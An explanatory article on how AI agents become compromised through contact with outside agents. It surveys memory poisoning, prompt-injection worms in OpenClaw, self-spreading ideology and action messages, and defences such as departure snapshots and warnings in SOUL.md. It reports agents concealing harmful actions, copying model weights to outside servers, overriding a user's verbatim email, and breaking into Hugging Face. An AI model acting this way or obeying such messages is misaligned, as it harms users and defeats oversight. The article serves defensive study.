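# AI agents that deal with outside agents and then return to a developer's internal systems: containment, auditing and practical safeguards

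## Agents that leave and come back

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a message, an agent takes a goal, picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action, sometimes for hours. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuous loop of planning, acting, reflecting and improving. It grades AI systems from 0, for those that give one fixed response per request, to 4, for those that plan, act and learn continuously, and it rates the top grade as hard to audit. This is partly because one agent can make thousands of tool calls, and the person in charge of it looks at very few of them (Lotfi and Karim, 2026, *Securing Agentic AI*).

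Some of those calls now reach agents that belong to somebody else. A developer (here, the company that builds or runs an agent) may send an agent out to get a quote from a supplier's agents, or to work with strangers' agents on shared code. Afterwards the developer usually wants the agent, or at least its notes, back among the company's own code, passwords and other agents. By then the agent has read text that outsiders wrote. How much harm that text can do inside the developer's systems depends on what the agent brings back.

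A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, does the rest. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all the code that runs between one call to the model and the next. This code picks the tool requests out of the model's output, runs them, formats the results, assembles the next prompt, shortens the history when it grows too long, and reads and writes memory. The harness has a large effect on how an agent performs. The paper cites measurements in which coding harnesses running the same model differed by up to 40 times in the amount of text processed per solved task. The harness matters even more for security, because it determines which outside text the model will see again, and when.

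That text can do harm because a model receives instructions and data in the same form. Lotfi and Karim trace several kinds of attack to the lack of a reliable separation between the two. The best known is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as instructions. In the EchoLeak case, a crafted email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to leak sensitive material without any action by the user. On InjecAgent, a benchmark from 2024, an agent built on a leading model of the time followed injected instructions in about a quarter of test cases. That figure is too old to describe current models, but they still lack a reliable separation between instructions and data.

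Data and instructions are harder to separate when agents talk to each other. Instructions to the reader are rarely legitimate on a web page, so they stand out. But a supplier's agent routinely makes legitimate requests, such as for a delivery address, a signed order or a choice between two licences. The buyer's agent could not complete a purchase if it ignored them all.

### What an agent carries

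A model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally do not change while the agent works with outsiders. The agent brings back state, which is everything it carries from one step or session to the next apart from the weights. Shah and Kathrotia sort state into four stores.

- The working context is the prompt as the model currently receives it: instructions, rule files, descriptions of tools, recalled memories, condensed history and recent results. It includes the KV cache, in which the server running the model keeps intermediate calculations on that text so as not to repeat them.
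- Session history is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt.
- Persistent memory holds records that later runs load, such as past events, facts and procedures.
- The external environment is whatever the agent acts on. For a coding agent this means files and running programs, for a web agent pages and browser sessions.

The harness constantly moves text between these stores. Reading a web page copies part of the environment into the working context. When the context fills up, compaction replaces its older parts with a summary. A memory write saves something from the session for later sessions, and at the start of a new session the harness loads memories and rule files back into the prompt. Shah and Kathrotia cite a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved the injected instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites. The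 agent made the memory entry in the ordinary course of its work, and the attacker never had access to the memory store.

The rule about weights has an exception when developers train models on their agents' runs. Developers sometimes keep transcripts of runs to train later models, and in reinforcement learning the score a run earns is used directly to adjust the weights. If those runs included contact with outsiders, outside text can influence the weights, and deleting a memory file will not undo that. This route is slower, and the developer can still filter the data before training. In ordinary deployment, the weights are the only part of a returned agent that needs no inspection. Starting the same model with none of the returned state is in effect the same as using an agent that never had outside contact.

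### Three forms of return

A return occurs when an agent gains access to the developer's internal environment, or when state it produced outside enters that environment. The agent may have run on the same server throughout, and the return may be a changed permission or a program opening a file that the agent wrote the day before.

In the simplest case, the harness continues the same session inside the developer's systems and adds new tools or credentials. Everything the outside agents wrote is still in the working context, either word for word or in a compacted summary. On the ConPACT test suite, which Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. After a long session, the summary may therefore include the outside agents' arguments but omit some of the developer's limits.

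More often, perhaps, the session ends and a new session starts with its notes. The new prompt contains no transcript of the outside conversation, but the notes summarize it, and summaries tend to omit their sources. Shah and Kathrotia describe "authority collapse", in which a memory system merges its records and keeps a claim but drops the limits that the claim's source placed on its use. For example, "The supplier's agent told us the software is certified" becomes "the software is certified". The effect appeared in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Agents also rely heavily on such notes because they have little other record of the past. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent that complained publicly about losing its past to compression and had registered a second Moltbook account after forgetting the first.

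Alternatively, the developer can discard the outside session, including its memory, and pass only a report to an internal agent. Harnesses that run several agents already do something similar when they give a sub-agent a task and its own separate context. This form brings back the least state, but the amount depends on the report's format. A field that accepts only a number leaves an outsider almost no room for instructions, though the number can still be a bad price. A page of free prose can carry instructions to the internal agent, which has no transcript to check the page against.

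### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company wants monitoring software for its servers. Its purchasing agent negotiates with the supplier's agents for an hour, with no access to the company's code. The agent returns with a price, an installation script, a summary for the manager and an updated memory file. The next morning, a fresh session loads the memory file to get the software installed, this time with access to the code repository and other internal agents.

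A person can check the price against the written quote, and the manager at least sees the summary. The script is a program from a stranger, a problem that software security has not solved after decades of work. Lotfi and Karim describe postmark-mcp, an add-on that gave agents access to email. It behaved correctly for fifteen releases, until one added line began copying every outgoing message to an attacker. The add-on reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed.

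It's possible that no person ever reads the memory file. The harness loads it automatically, and the morning session treats it as its own notes. The file might contain the claims that the installer needs administrator rights and that the supplier's product has already been through a security review. Both may be true. But the supplier's agent may have been mistaken or repeated a careless claim from another customer's file, or somebody may have planted the claims on purpose. The wording would be the same in each case, and the morning session has no record of the exchange that produced them.

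Security researcher Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta": an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out (Fortune, 2026). The company in the example seems to have followed this rule of thumb, since the session that dealt with the supplier had no access to the code. But the memory file undoes the separation by carrying untrusted content from the evening session into the morning session, which has the private data. In most companies, a session with repository access can also reach the network.

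An agent that returns from dealing with outsiders may also influence the other internal agents it can reach. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mind Viruses* that few of a company's agents ever deal with outsiders, so anyone who wants to influence the rest has to go through those few. In their experiments, ideas spread between agents through messages and memory files, but a brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread.

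### Where agents meet outsiders in 2026

Commerce between companies is the setting closest to the example. Agents from different firms need a common way to find each other and hand over work. The dominant standard is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and passed to the Linux Foundation that June. According to Lotfi and Karim, more than 150 organisations have adopted it, and it has absorbed a competing protocol from IBM. A remote agent publishes an Agent Card that lists its skills, the client's agent sends it a task, and the remote agent returns a result. The client cannot inspect the remote agent's model, memory or tools.

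A2A was built for communication and leaves most questions of trust to whoever implements it. The skills listed on an Agent Card are the remote agent's own untested claims. Identity isn't passed along a chain of delegation, so each agent can identify only its immediate caller. If the supplier's agent passes part of the job to a subcontractor's agent, the purchasing agent may have no indication that a third company wrote some of the text it brings back. It is hard to establish how much buying already happens this way. *AI #196*, a late November 2026 newsletter by thezvi, describes agentic commerce as "rising rapidly", but a count of adopters doesn't measure completed purchases.

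According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents most commonly work together on shared coding projects. In their test environment, a fair example of such a project, six agents take tasks from one queue, work in the same set of files, send each other private messages, and each keep a file named MEMORY.md. Before a run ends, the experimenters warn the agents that their context is about to disappear and give them one last turn to write in that file. An agent's successor would start from what it wrote there. In a project with outside contributors, files in the repository also act as messages, because an agent that opens one reads whatever the last agent left.

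OpenClaw has brought agents of this kind to private users. It is a free, open-source harness that the programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, and according to IBM's *OpenClaw*, it can manage email and calendars, run commands, act through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and keep a persistent memory. Users extend it with skills, which are folders of instructions for doing a task, sometimes with code. Fortune reported in February 2026 that a malicious skill had reached the front page of ClawHub, the public directory for skills. If a user has several copies of a skill, OpenClaw uses the one in the agent's current workspace, where files from outside also tend to land.

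OpenClaw is changing fast. Version 2.0, released on August 30, 2026, reworked memory, skills, security and collaboration, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). It let several people share a session, but left the sandbox, a sealed-off area for running untrusted code, off by default. A later release, documented in OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), added full backups, which developers can use to restore an agent to its state before it went out.

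Many OpenClaw agents have met on Moltbook, a discussion site where agents post and humans are supposed only to watch. Matt Schlicht launched it on January 28, 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Schlicht has said that agents check the site about every half hour, so a participating agent reads text from strangers all day without anyone asking it to.

The site's size is easy to overstate. Fortune (2026) reported on February 6 that it had more than 1.6 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of more than 90 agents each. By the time Meta bought the site, the claimed total was about 2.8 million, though TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* notes that two independent studies found far fewer active agents. In June the site reported about 207,000 agents with a verified human owner, roughly 7% of those registered.

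It is also uncertain whether an agent on Moltbook is dealing with other agents. In February, a researcher at Wiz found that he could pose as any agent on the site and rewrite any existing post. Moltbook fixed the fault, but he also saw no way to tell an agent's post from a person's. *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*, in The Hans India, quotes Meta's Vishal Shah, who described the attraction of the purchase as a registry in which agents are verified and tied to human owners. Such a registry would help a developer find out who is to blame for a message, but it would not make the message safer to read, because a verified agent can pass on text from an unverified one.

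## What counts as a compromised agent

The purchasing agent will and should come back from the supplier changed in some way, because the company sent it to learn something. A definition of compromise has to separate the changes the developer wanted from those it would undo if it knew about them.

One way to define compromise is to compare the returned agent with a departure snapshot, a copy of its state saved just before outside contact. Suppose the snapshot were given the legitimate information that the agent gathered outside. The agent is compromised if, in some situation it could meet, it would be more likely than the snapshot to take an action the developer would reject. The definition compares likelihoods because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can act well in one run and badly in the next.

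*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison of this kind, though without any outsiders. In a first session, an agent was given a bad goal that it could not act on, but it could write notes to persistent memory. A second session, with neutral instructions and an unrelated task, then loaded the notes. In the control runs, both sessions had neutral instructions. In a scenario set at a bank's fraud desk, Gemini 3.1 Pro froze an innocent customer's account in 7 of 8 runs when the first session had the bad goal, and in none of 8 control runs. The gap between the two rates suggests that the notes caused the freezes, whereas a single frozen account could have been a misjudgement.

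### Testing the clauses

The definition depends on what the agent would do, so harmful text in its memory is not enough. *MemoryDojo* (2026) scores an attack by a later session's actions and final reply, so a planted sentence that no session acts on counts as a failed attack. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether an assistant stored a planted memory, whether a later session retrieved it, and whether that session acted on it. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the planted memories. But the full attack, from storage to the behaviour the attacker wanted, succeeded in only 41% to 74% of conversational tests, so counting planted memories would overstate the number of compromised agents.

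A single bad action isn't enough to show that an agent is compromised. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file. The system log would look the same whether the user asked for the deletion or poisoned content led to it.

The developer also can't rely on asking the agent whether it has been compromised. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes a small qualitative study in which researchers altered entries in an agent's working memory. The agent often noticed the change while it still had the conversation the entry came from, but never after a reset had discarded that conversation. In an example from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an agent checked a suspicious file from an outside server against its own memory, found the same instruction there, and accepted the file. The instruction had reached the memory through an earlier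 infected file. A departure snapshot is useful for comparison because outside contact has not altered it.

An agent may already have faults when the snapshot is taken. If it returns with only those faults, it is not compromised, though it may be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and left each other notes on an improvised message board. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson thinks that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Comparing these agents with their earlier versions would show only what the board added.

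Honest errors belong here too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested email assistants whose users had asked only for a summary. Some emails falsely claimed that the assistant was authorised to reply, while matching emails said only that a reply would be fine. An assistant built on LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, replied to 54% of the emails with the false claim and 50% of those without it. The false claim therefore accounts for about four percentage points, and the rest was the assistant's poor judgement, which the snapshot would share.

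"Legitimate" is the hardest word in the definition to apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian imagine an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the approval happened, which the agent often can't find out before it has to decide. Two prompt-injection filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling emails with false authority from the others, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. A developer who investigates later can ask the head of department. Information is legitimate if it is true and the agent was entitled to rely on it. A false claim fails even if the person or agent that made it believed it, so a supplier's innocent mistake can compromise the purchasing agent. The motive matters for blame, but the developer has to remove the false entry either way.

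An agent persuaded by true reasons is not compromised, because the same reasons would persuade the snapshot. But comparing the agent with the snapshot would not detect a supplier that mentions only the truths that favour its product, because a snapshot given the same selection would make the same choice. The remedy, as with human salespeople, is a second source of information. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that pairs clean and poisoned versions of memory formation, found that storing identical experiences in a different order can change what an agent does later. An outsider who controls the order might therefore do damage with true records alone. To catch this, the developer would have to give the snapshot the same facts in an order the outsider did not choose.

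The last clause leaves the decision to the developer, who may reject a change even if it does no great harm. In one of Das and colleagues' scenarios, a user dictates an email and asks the agent to send it verbatim, but the agent sends a softened version to protect her from herself. The developer may also approve of a surprising change after seeing the reason for it. For example, the purchasing agent may have learned to order through the supplier's portal because orders there cost less.

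The definition does not cover leaks. The purchasing agent may tell the supplier the company's maximum price and return unchanged. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian cite tests of conversations between agents in which privacy violations occurred in up to 88% of cases. Leaks can also happen without an attack. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a research group's agent that saves one scientist's methods in a shared file and later reveals her unpublished work while summarizing the group's activities for a colleague. After a leak, the developer should change any leaked password or rethink the negotiation. Restoring the agent from its snapshot would not help, since the restored agent would leak again.

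### Kinds of compromise

How to remove a compromise depends on which part of the agent's state has changed. When an agent's instructions are hijacked, it obeys an outsider during a task, for instance by sending the supplier a document unrelated to the purchase. The outsider's instruction disappears when the session ends unless the agent or the harness has saved it.

A changed standing goal lasts longer because the harness loads it at every start. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which testers persuaded an agent to write a "constitution" with them and keep a link to it in its memory file. An outsider could still edit the document, and the testers later added "holidays" that called for particular behaviour from the agent. The agent complied by trying to shut down other agents, removing people from a chat server and sending unauthorised emails. Anyone who inspected the memory file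 before the holidays were added would have found a link to a harmless document.

How strongly such a goal affects an agent depends on where the agent stores it. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran chains of agents that met in pairs and lost their context between meetings. Agents that had saved a self-propagating message in SOUL.md, a file that the harness copies into the standing instructions, infected their next partner in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in any other file. The latter failed mostly because they overlooked or dismissed the message when they next started.

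A false stored fact gives the agent wrong information to work with but leaves its goals and reasoning intact. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a marketing page that makes an assistant remember that its user prefers a certain brand of drinks. In tests from *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), one session corrupts a saved value, and an ordinary user later asks the agent to use the value on file. For the purchasing agent, that value could be the supplier's bank account. In attacks from *AgentLAB* (2026), an agent stores hidden text as its user's preferences, so a harmful request then looks like something the user has always wanted.

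A shifted disposition is harder to identify, because nothing in the state reads like an order. In one version of their experiment, Das and colleagues gave the first agent instructions that described only its values, such as a belief that its continued operation was essential to its users, with no bad goal and no directive to save anything. The second session still took the bad action in 18% of runs, compared with 58% when the instructions spelled out the goal. The experimenters had used an automated search to find descriptions that would work, so the 18% figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. Anderson also points to research on leanings that pass between models through text with no visible connection to those leanings.

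Finally, a tool or file the agent uses may have changed even though its memory has not. One of the messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested caused agents to alter git, the program that records versions of code, so that it silently added a mark to every file they committed. Wiping the agent's memory would leave the alteration in place. A departure snapshot helps here only if it covers the tools and files as well as the notes.

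### Carriers and dormant agents

A carrier passes on harmful content without acting on it. In the chains of paired agents, some messages kept spreading after their ideology had faded. Over several meetings, one message about American dominance became a note about the importance of the processors and operating system the agents ran on.

Whether a carrier is compromised depends on what the snapshot would have done with the same content. If the agent copies a message because the message led it to, its behaviour has changed and it is compromised. If it only fetches a file the developer sent it to get, it has done its job, and the danger is to the next agent that opens the file, which may be far more susceptible. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused their messages, deleted them and warned its partner, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku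 4.5.

A dormant agent acts on its compromise only when a later condition is met, such as a certain date or a new permission. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) warns that conventional security tests are very unlikely to find such conditional instructions in an agent's memory. Because the definition covers any situation the agent could meet, a dormant agent counts as compromised from the day it returns, even if it has behaved perfectly since.

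A malicious note can lie dormant in an agent's memory for many sessions and still take effect. Das and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and scenario, running up to 100 unrelated sessions between the one that wrote the note and the one that could act on it. In eight of the ten, these sessions added a great deal to the memory. In five of those eight, agents acted on the note at close to the maximum rate throughout. In the other three, which involved the most harmful actions, the rate fell. In one of those three, an agent in an intervening session had recognised the note as malicious and added a warning to the memory.

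The agents often failed to wait for the opportunity, though. They attempted the bad action in 72% of runs where the opportunity existed and in 32% of runs where it did not. A test that fails to reproduce the trigger may therefore still catch a dormant agent, especially if the developer repeats the test. The chance of catching one depends heavily on the scenario, since the rate of premature attempts ranged from 0% to 85%.

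### The purchasing agent again

Suppose the purchasing agent now prefers the supplier for good reasons. The developer can check this by giving the snapshot the quote, the test results and the contract terms, without the sales talk, and asking for a recommendation. If the snapshot chooses the same supplier, the agent's preference is legitimate learning. But the agent's memory file may have kept only the preference and not the reasons for it. If a competitor halves its price by next spring, that note would lead the agent to a choice that the snapshot would not make with current facts. The note would then be a false stored fact, even though nobody had edited it.

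It is less clear whether an agent with a harmless enthusiasm counts as compromised. In one experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues seeded a team of coding agents with a love of whales. The agents left their assigned work, wrote code for translating whale calls, and planned to contact whale researchers, which they couldn't do because they had no email. A developer waiting for the original code would object to this, even though a love of whales is harmless. Most developers wouldn't mind if the purchasing agent merely ended its report with a fact about sperm whales. Whether the enthusiasm counts as a compromise depends on how much work it displaces.

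Now suppose the agent has stored a false "standard procedure" that lets software from this supplier skip the security review. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) separates memories of facts and past experiences from memories of procedures, which directly govern what the agent does, and rates procedures as the more serious target. An attacker may not have to write the procedure. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), planted records of supposedly successful past work led agents to skip validation without any explicit harmful instruction.

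The agent with the false procedure is compromised before it installs anything, though the procedure's wording may give no sign of this. Das and colleagues had a model screen each note before storage. The screening cut the success rate from 48% to 14% of runs for plainly harmful goals, but only from 68% to 40% for goals that were merely undesirable in context, because those notes often looked like ordinary policies or lessons. The developer has a better check here than the wording, because it knows whether its company has such a procedure.

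Last, the agent may hand the installation script to an internal agent without running it or following any instructions in it. The snapshot would have done the same, so the purchasing agent is a carrier and is not compromised. Clearing the agent does not show that the script is safe, so the developer still needs to examine the script before letting it through.

### Inherited misalignment

The morning session that loads the purchasing agent's notes has had no contact with the supplier. Researchers disagree about whether to call it misaligned if it acts on a bad note. Das and colleagues define a misaligned agent as one that pursues a goal its operator or user did not request and would not endorse. Yet they call the agent in their second session "aligned" because it starts with no bad goal of its own. In one scenario, this agent destroys the only copy of a team's operating manuals. When the original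 goal was explicit, the second agent concealed its bad action from the user in 53% of the runs where it took one. Under their definition, it would seem to qualify as misaligned.

The controls support the milder description. When the first session did not include the bad goal, no model later pursued it in any scenario. The second agent had ordinary weights and instructions, and it acted like an employee following a forged memo. On this view, the fault lies in the notes. A developer can test the model with a clean context before release and, after outside contact, focus on checking the notes and files the agent brings back, for instance by giving them to a fresh copy of the model and watching what it does.

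Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI that starts with largely benign motives can acquire dangerous ones during deployment, through shared code, memory files and other context. The post considers this the most plausible near-term route to consistent misalignment, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time. If motives can change this way, tests before release cover only the ones the AI started with. A developer who accepts the argument therefore has to test the model together with the state it carries, and test again as that state changes.

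Anderson adds that a group of agents may itself be misaligned. In the Hugging Face attack, contact with the message board may have made each agent less aligned, or the swarm as a whole may have been less aligned than its members. In the second case, a developer could test each returned agent separately, find nothing wrong, and still need to test them together.

The broader view, which counts an agent's notes as part of the agent, is safer when deciding whether to readmit it, because the internal environment gives its credentials to the model and its notes together. In one scenario from Das and colleagues, the bad action was to copy the model's weights to an outside server. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 1 of 8 runs when it had written the notes itself, and in 5 of 8 when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had written them. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Sol only on its own notes would have greatly underestimated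 the risk. But models also differ in how readily they follow a bad note, and a developer can measure that before release with a continuation test, which checks whether a model continues, corrects or ignores misconduct already in its context.

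## How one agent changes another

Text from a supplier's agents can change the purchasing agent in four ways. The harness may copy the text into the purchasing agent's prompt or memory, regardless of how that agent judges it. Another agent may openly persuade it. It may see what other agents do and start doing the same. Or it may pick up a leaning from wording that seems irrelevant to everyone involved. A defence against one of these often doesn't stop another. For example, telling an agent to distrust odd requests may protect it from persuasion, but doesn't help when nobody makes a request.

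### Copying by the harness

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) built small teams in which the first agent read an outside document and the others planned, summarized and edited. A planted instruction in the document told each agent to do something harmful and to repeat the instruction in its output. In one arrangement, every agent saw the full message history, so the planted text reached all of them even if an agent in the middle ignored it. In the other, each agent saw only part of the history, so the instruction stopped spreading if one agent failed to repeat it. The attack succeeded about 20% less often in the second arrangement, where an instruction without the request to repeat it rarely got past two agents.

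These tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the success rates are of historical interest only. Later work also supports their finding that a stronger model is not automatically safer. GPT-4o ignored the planted text more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but when it followed the text, it carried out the attack more accurately.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, each with a private memory. The harness scored memories for recency, relevance and importance, and put the top three into the agent's prompt. When the planted text could inflate its own importance score, it reached every agent in a town of ten after about five turns, and in a town of fifty after about eleven. Without the inflated score, it soon died out. The spread therefore depended heavily on whether the harness kept putting the text into the agents' prompts.

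*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; first titled *ClawWorm*) tested an attack on a March 2026 release of the real OpenClaw software. The attack gets an agent to write a message into its main configuration file. OpenClaw loads this file at every start, and the agent then sends the message to other agents it meets. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded.

The message travelled as a link to a web page, a skill from the public directory, or text that the infected agent had to write out itself. Skills worked best, at 82%, and no model reliably resisted them. The attack spread for up to five hops from agent to agent, and most failures along the way happened because models garbled the text. A web page or a skill avoids this problem because every victim fetches the same file. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues found no public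 deployment that had switched on the controls needed to stop it from spreading.

### Persuasion in a coding team

In the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, a message spreads only if agents accept it. The first experiment uses the six-agent coding team described earlier. One agent starts with instructions that give it an ideology and an urge to spread it, and its only tool is private messaging with the others. Each agent has 30 turns. Two of the ideologies are mostly benign (whale protection and AI welfare) and two are harmful (AI supremacy over humans, and world dominance by one country, tested separately for China, the United States and Germany).

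The researchers didn't know in advance which wording would spread, so they had another model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite the instructions over about nine generations and kept the versions that converted the most agents. The results show what a persistent attacker might achieve. An ordinary stranger with a strong opinion would probably convert fewer agents.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each agent was infected by scoring the agent's final MEMORY.md file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. For the whale ideology, an agent that just retold a story about whales scored 1, while a 3 required something of its own, such as a new argument or a plan for a conservation tool. The team had also tried judging whole transcripts and questioning the agents afterwards, but found both too noisy. The memory file test is strict and can miss an agent that changed its behaviour without writing anything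 down. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, appeared to resist the AI welfare ideology because it never recorded it, which the researchers attributed mostly to weak capabilities.

The benign ideologies spread among teams of Claude Haiku 4.5 and teams of Gemini 3 Flash, while the harmful ones generally spread only among the Gemini teams. In a comparison of more models, AI supremacy took hold in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

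The spread also depended on which agents could message each other. When the infected agent could message only one colleague, who could then message the rest, far fewer agents adopted the ideology. The colleague usually failed to pass it on. In the fully connected team, much of the spread came directly from the first agent, which could keep repeating itself to everyone for the whole run.

Gemini agents converted to a belief in AI supremacy stopped their assigned work, and many wrote slogans into files that run at startup. They often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues who had not joined, and some of these conversations were between agents that had both started without that belief. Seriously harmful actions were rare, though in 1 of 20 runs an agent probed the cloud platform that hosted the test.

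### A chain of strangers

The second experiment, the chain of paired agents, models a large, loose network. Each agent has its own computer and gets ten turns with its partner before the harness erases the conversation, so a message can survive only in files. Each agent's standing instructions are in a file called SOUL.md, which starts with OpenClaw's default text.

The researchers write the message into the first agent's SOUL.md and have it meet a fixed number of clean agents in parallel. A judge model then checks whether each partner's files contain the message and would probably lead the partner to pass it on. Partners that pass both checks then meet a new batch of clean agents. Because the number of meetings stays fixed, the share of partners newly infected at each hop is an estimate of how contagious the message still is.

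Ideologies could survive ten hops, but they often became milder along the way. Agents blended them with the default text in SOUL.md and reworded them to be more acceptable. The messages that best preserved their content were ones that required agents to copy them word for word. None of the harmful ideologies spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5.

Messages that asked for an action spread better. Four of them spread on both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. These asked agents to leave a text file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly alter git, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. Their infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop, then held roughly steady. A fifth message, which asked agents to send out secrets, failed completely on Haiku.

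Haiku rejected every harmful ideology but passed on a message that deleted people's files. GPT-5.4, which was as susceptible as Haiku in the chain, had also rejected AI supremacy in the coding team. Perhaps a model can recognize an extreme political programme and still accept a harmful chore that looks like routine maintenance, as the messages presented their actions as useful. A developer who tests a model only with extreme opinions may therefore overestimate how well it resists harmful messages.

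Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, to a lesser degree, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to self-replication itself. Sonnet resisted even the benign actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro began to give way when the researchers replaced its SOUL.md with a line saying its soul was not yet defined.

Messages in SOUL.md spread better than those in other files, as described earlier, and the full results show where the others failed:

| Where the infected agent held the message | Partner infected | Sender failed to pass it on | Partner did not take it up |
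|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, written by the researchers (first agent) | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| SOUL.md, written by the agent | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The last two rows differ mostly because agents that stored the message outside SOUL.md made no attempt to infect anyone two thirds of the time. When they did try, they still succeeded a little more than half the time. Only 12% of infected agents stored the message outside SOUL.md, so the 17% is based on fewer cases than the 55%.

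Many of the evolved messages shared an odd style, with themes of resonance, nodes, consciousness and surviving erasure. Kimi K2.5 used these themes about as often before any selection, so they probably come mainly from how language models portray a spreading idea. The themes seem to help messages spread somewhat. When the researchers removed them, harmful ideologies usually spread less well, though one version did better, and the removal made little difference to most of the action messages. A monitor that looks for mystical language would catch some of these messages and miss others.

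### Idle, busy and warned agents

Agents with no task and no defined character were the easiest to infect. Giving them a coding task lowered the rate, usually because an infected agent would resume, find its project files and work on the project without passing the message along. Busy agents were not more sceptical. A task therefore protects the next agent more than the one doing the task, which may already have run the requested script. Strong personalities did not protect agents from the action messages either. For example, an agent told to talk like a pirate accepted the message in pirate language.

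Telling agents that they had joined a social network made them much more suspicious of what they read. Calling the source untrusted seems to help even if the message stays the same.

The most effective change was adding a paragraph to the end of SOUL.md. It warned agents that some other agents carried self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. With this warning, the four action messages stopped spreading entirely. Some warned agents persuaded infected partners to clean up their own SOUL.md files. The researchers wrote the paragraph in one attempt, without tuning it.

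The researchers then tried to defeat the warning by testing more than 150 messages against warned Haiku agents over 15 generations. The model that wrote the messages could read the failed conversations and adapt. No message got beyond the first hop. In a few cases, a warned agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the message on. That refusal would protect other agents in the network, but if the action was to delete a developer's files, the developer would still lose them.

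The team ran this stress test on one model, with one way of generating attacks. Every successful message they produced relied on an explicit request to spread, which is what the warning describes. They could not rule out a subtler message, or one that first gets the agent to ignore its instructions. The warning is also much less applicable when an outsider wants only to make the purchasing agent do something. Within these limits, it takes little enough effort to be worth using, and a developer can test it on its own agents.

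### When spread grows

Suppose an infected agent meets *k* clean agents before it loses the message, and infects each with probability *p*. On average it infects

R = k × p

others. If R is above 1, each generation of infected agents is larger than the last, and after *n* generations one infected agent has led to about Rⁿ new ones. If R is below 1, the message dies out. Put another way, an agent has to meet more than 1/*p* others for the message to grow.

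For agents that stored the message in SOUL.md, *p* was 0.55, so the threshold is 1/0.55, or about 1.8, and two meetings are enough to keep the message spreading. For those that stored it in another file, *p* was 0.17 and the threshold is 5.9, so six meetings are needed. In the experiment, 88% of infected agents used SOUL.md and 12% used another file, which gives an average *p* of about 0.5. With two meetings each, R is almost exactly 1 and the message only just keeps spreading. With three, R is 1.5 and the tenth generation has about 58 newly infected agents.

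These are averages, and a message that starts with one agent can easily die out by chance. With three meetings and *p* at 0.5, there is a one-in-eight chance that the first agent infects nobody. When later generations are included, the chance that the message dies out is a little under a quarter.

Real networks differ from this calculation in several ways. One is that clean agents become scarcer as the infection spreads, so infected agents more often meet agents that already have the message. In Lee and Tiwari's towns, the spread was fast at first and then levelled off. In a company with twenty internal agents, it would level off after a few generations, so the first hop or two matter far more than the long-run growth rate.

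Some of the agents may also be immune. If half of an agent's contacts run a model that refuses the message, R falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and the message dies out. A company that runs all its agents on one model loses this protection if that model is susceptible, though it faces little risk from this message if the model is immune.

Agents also differ in how many others they contact. A coordinating agent that gives orders to thirty others could infect fifteen of them in one step at *p* = 0.5, while a sub-agent that reports only to its coordinator can infect at most one. An average over the whole company hides this difference. Well-connected agents also usually encounter the message early, because it can reach them through more contacts.

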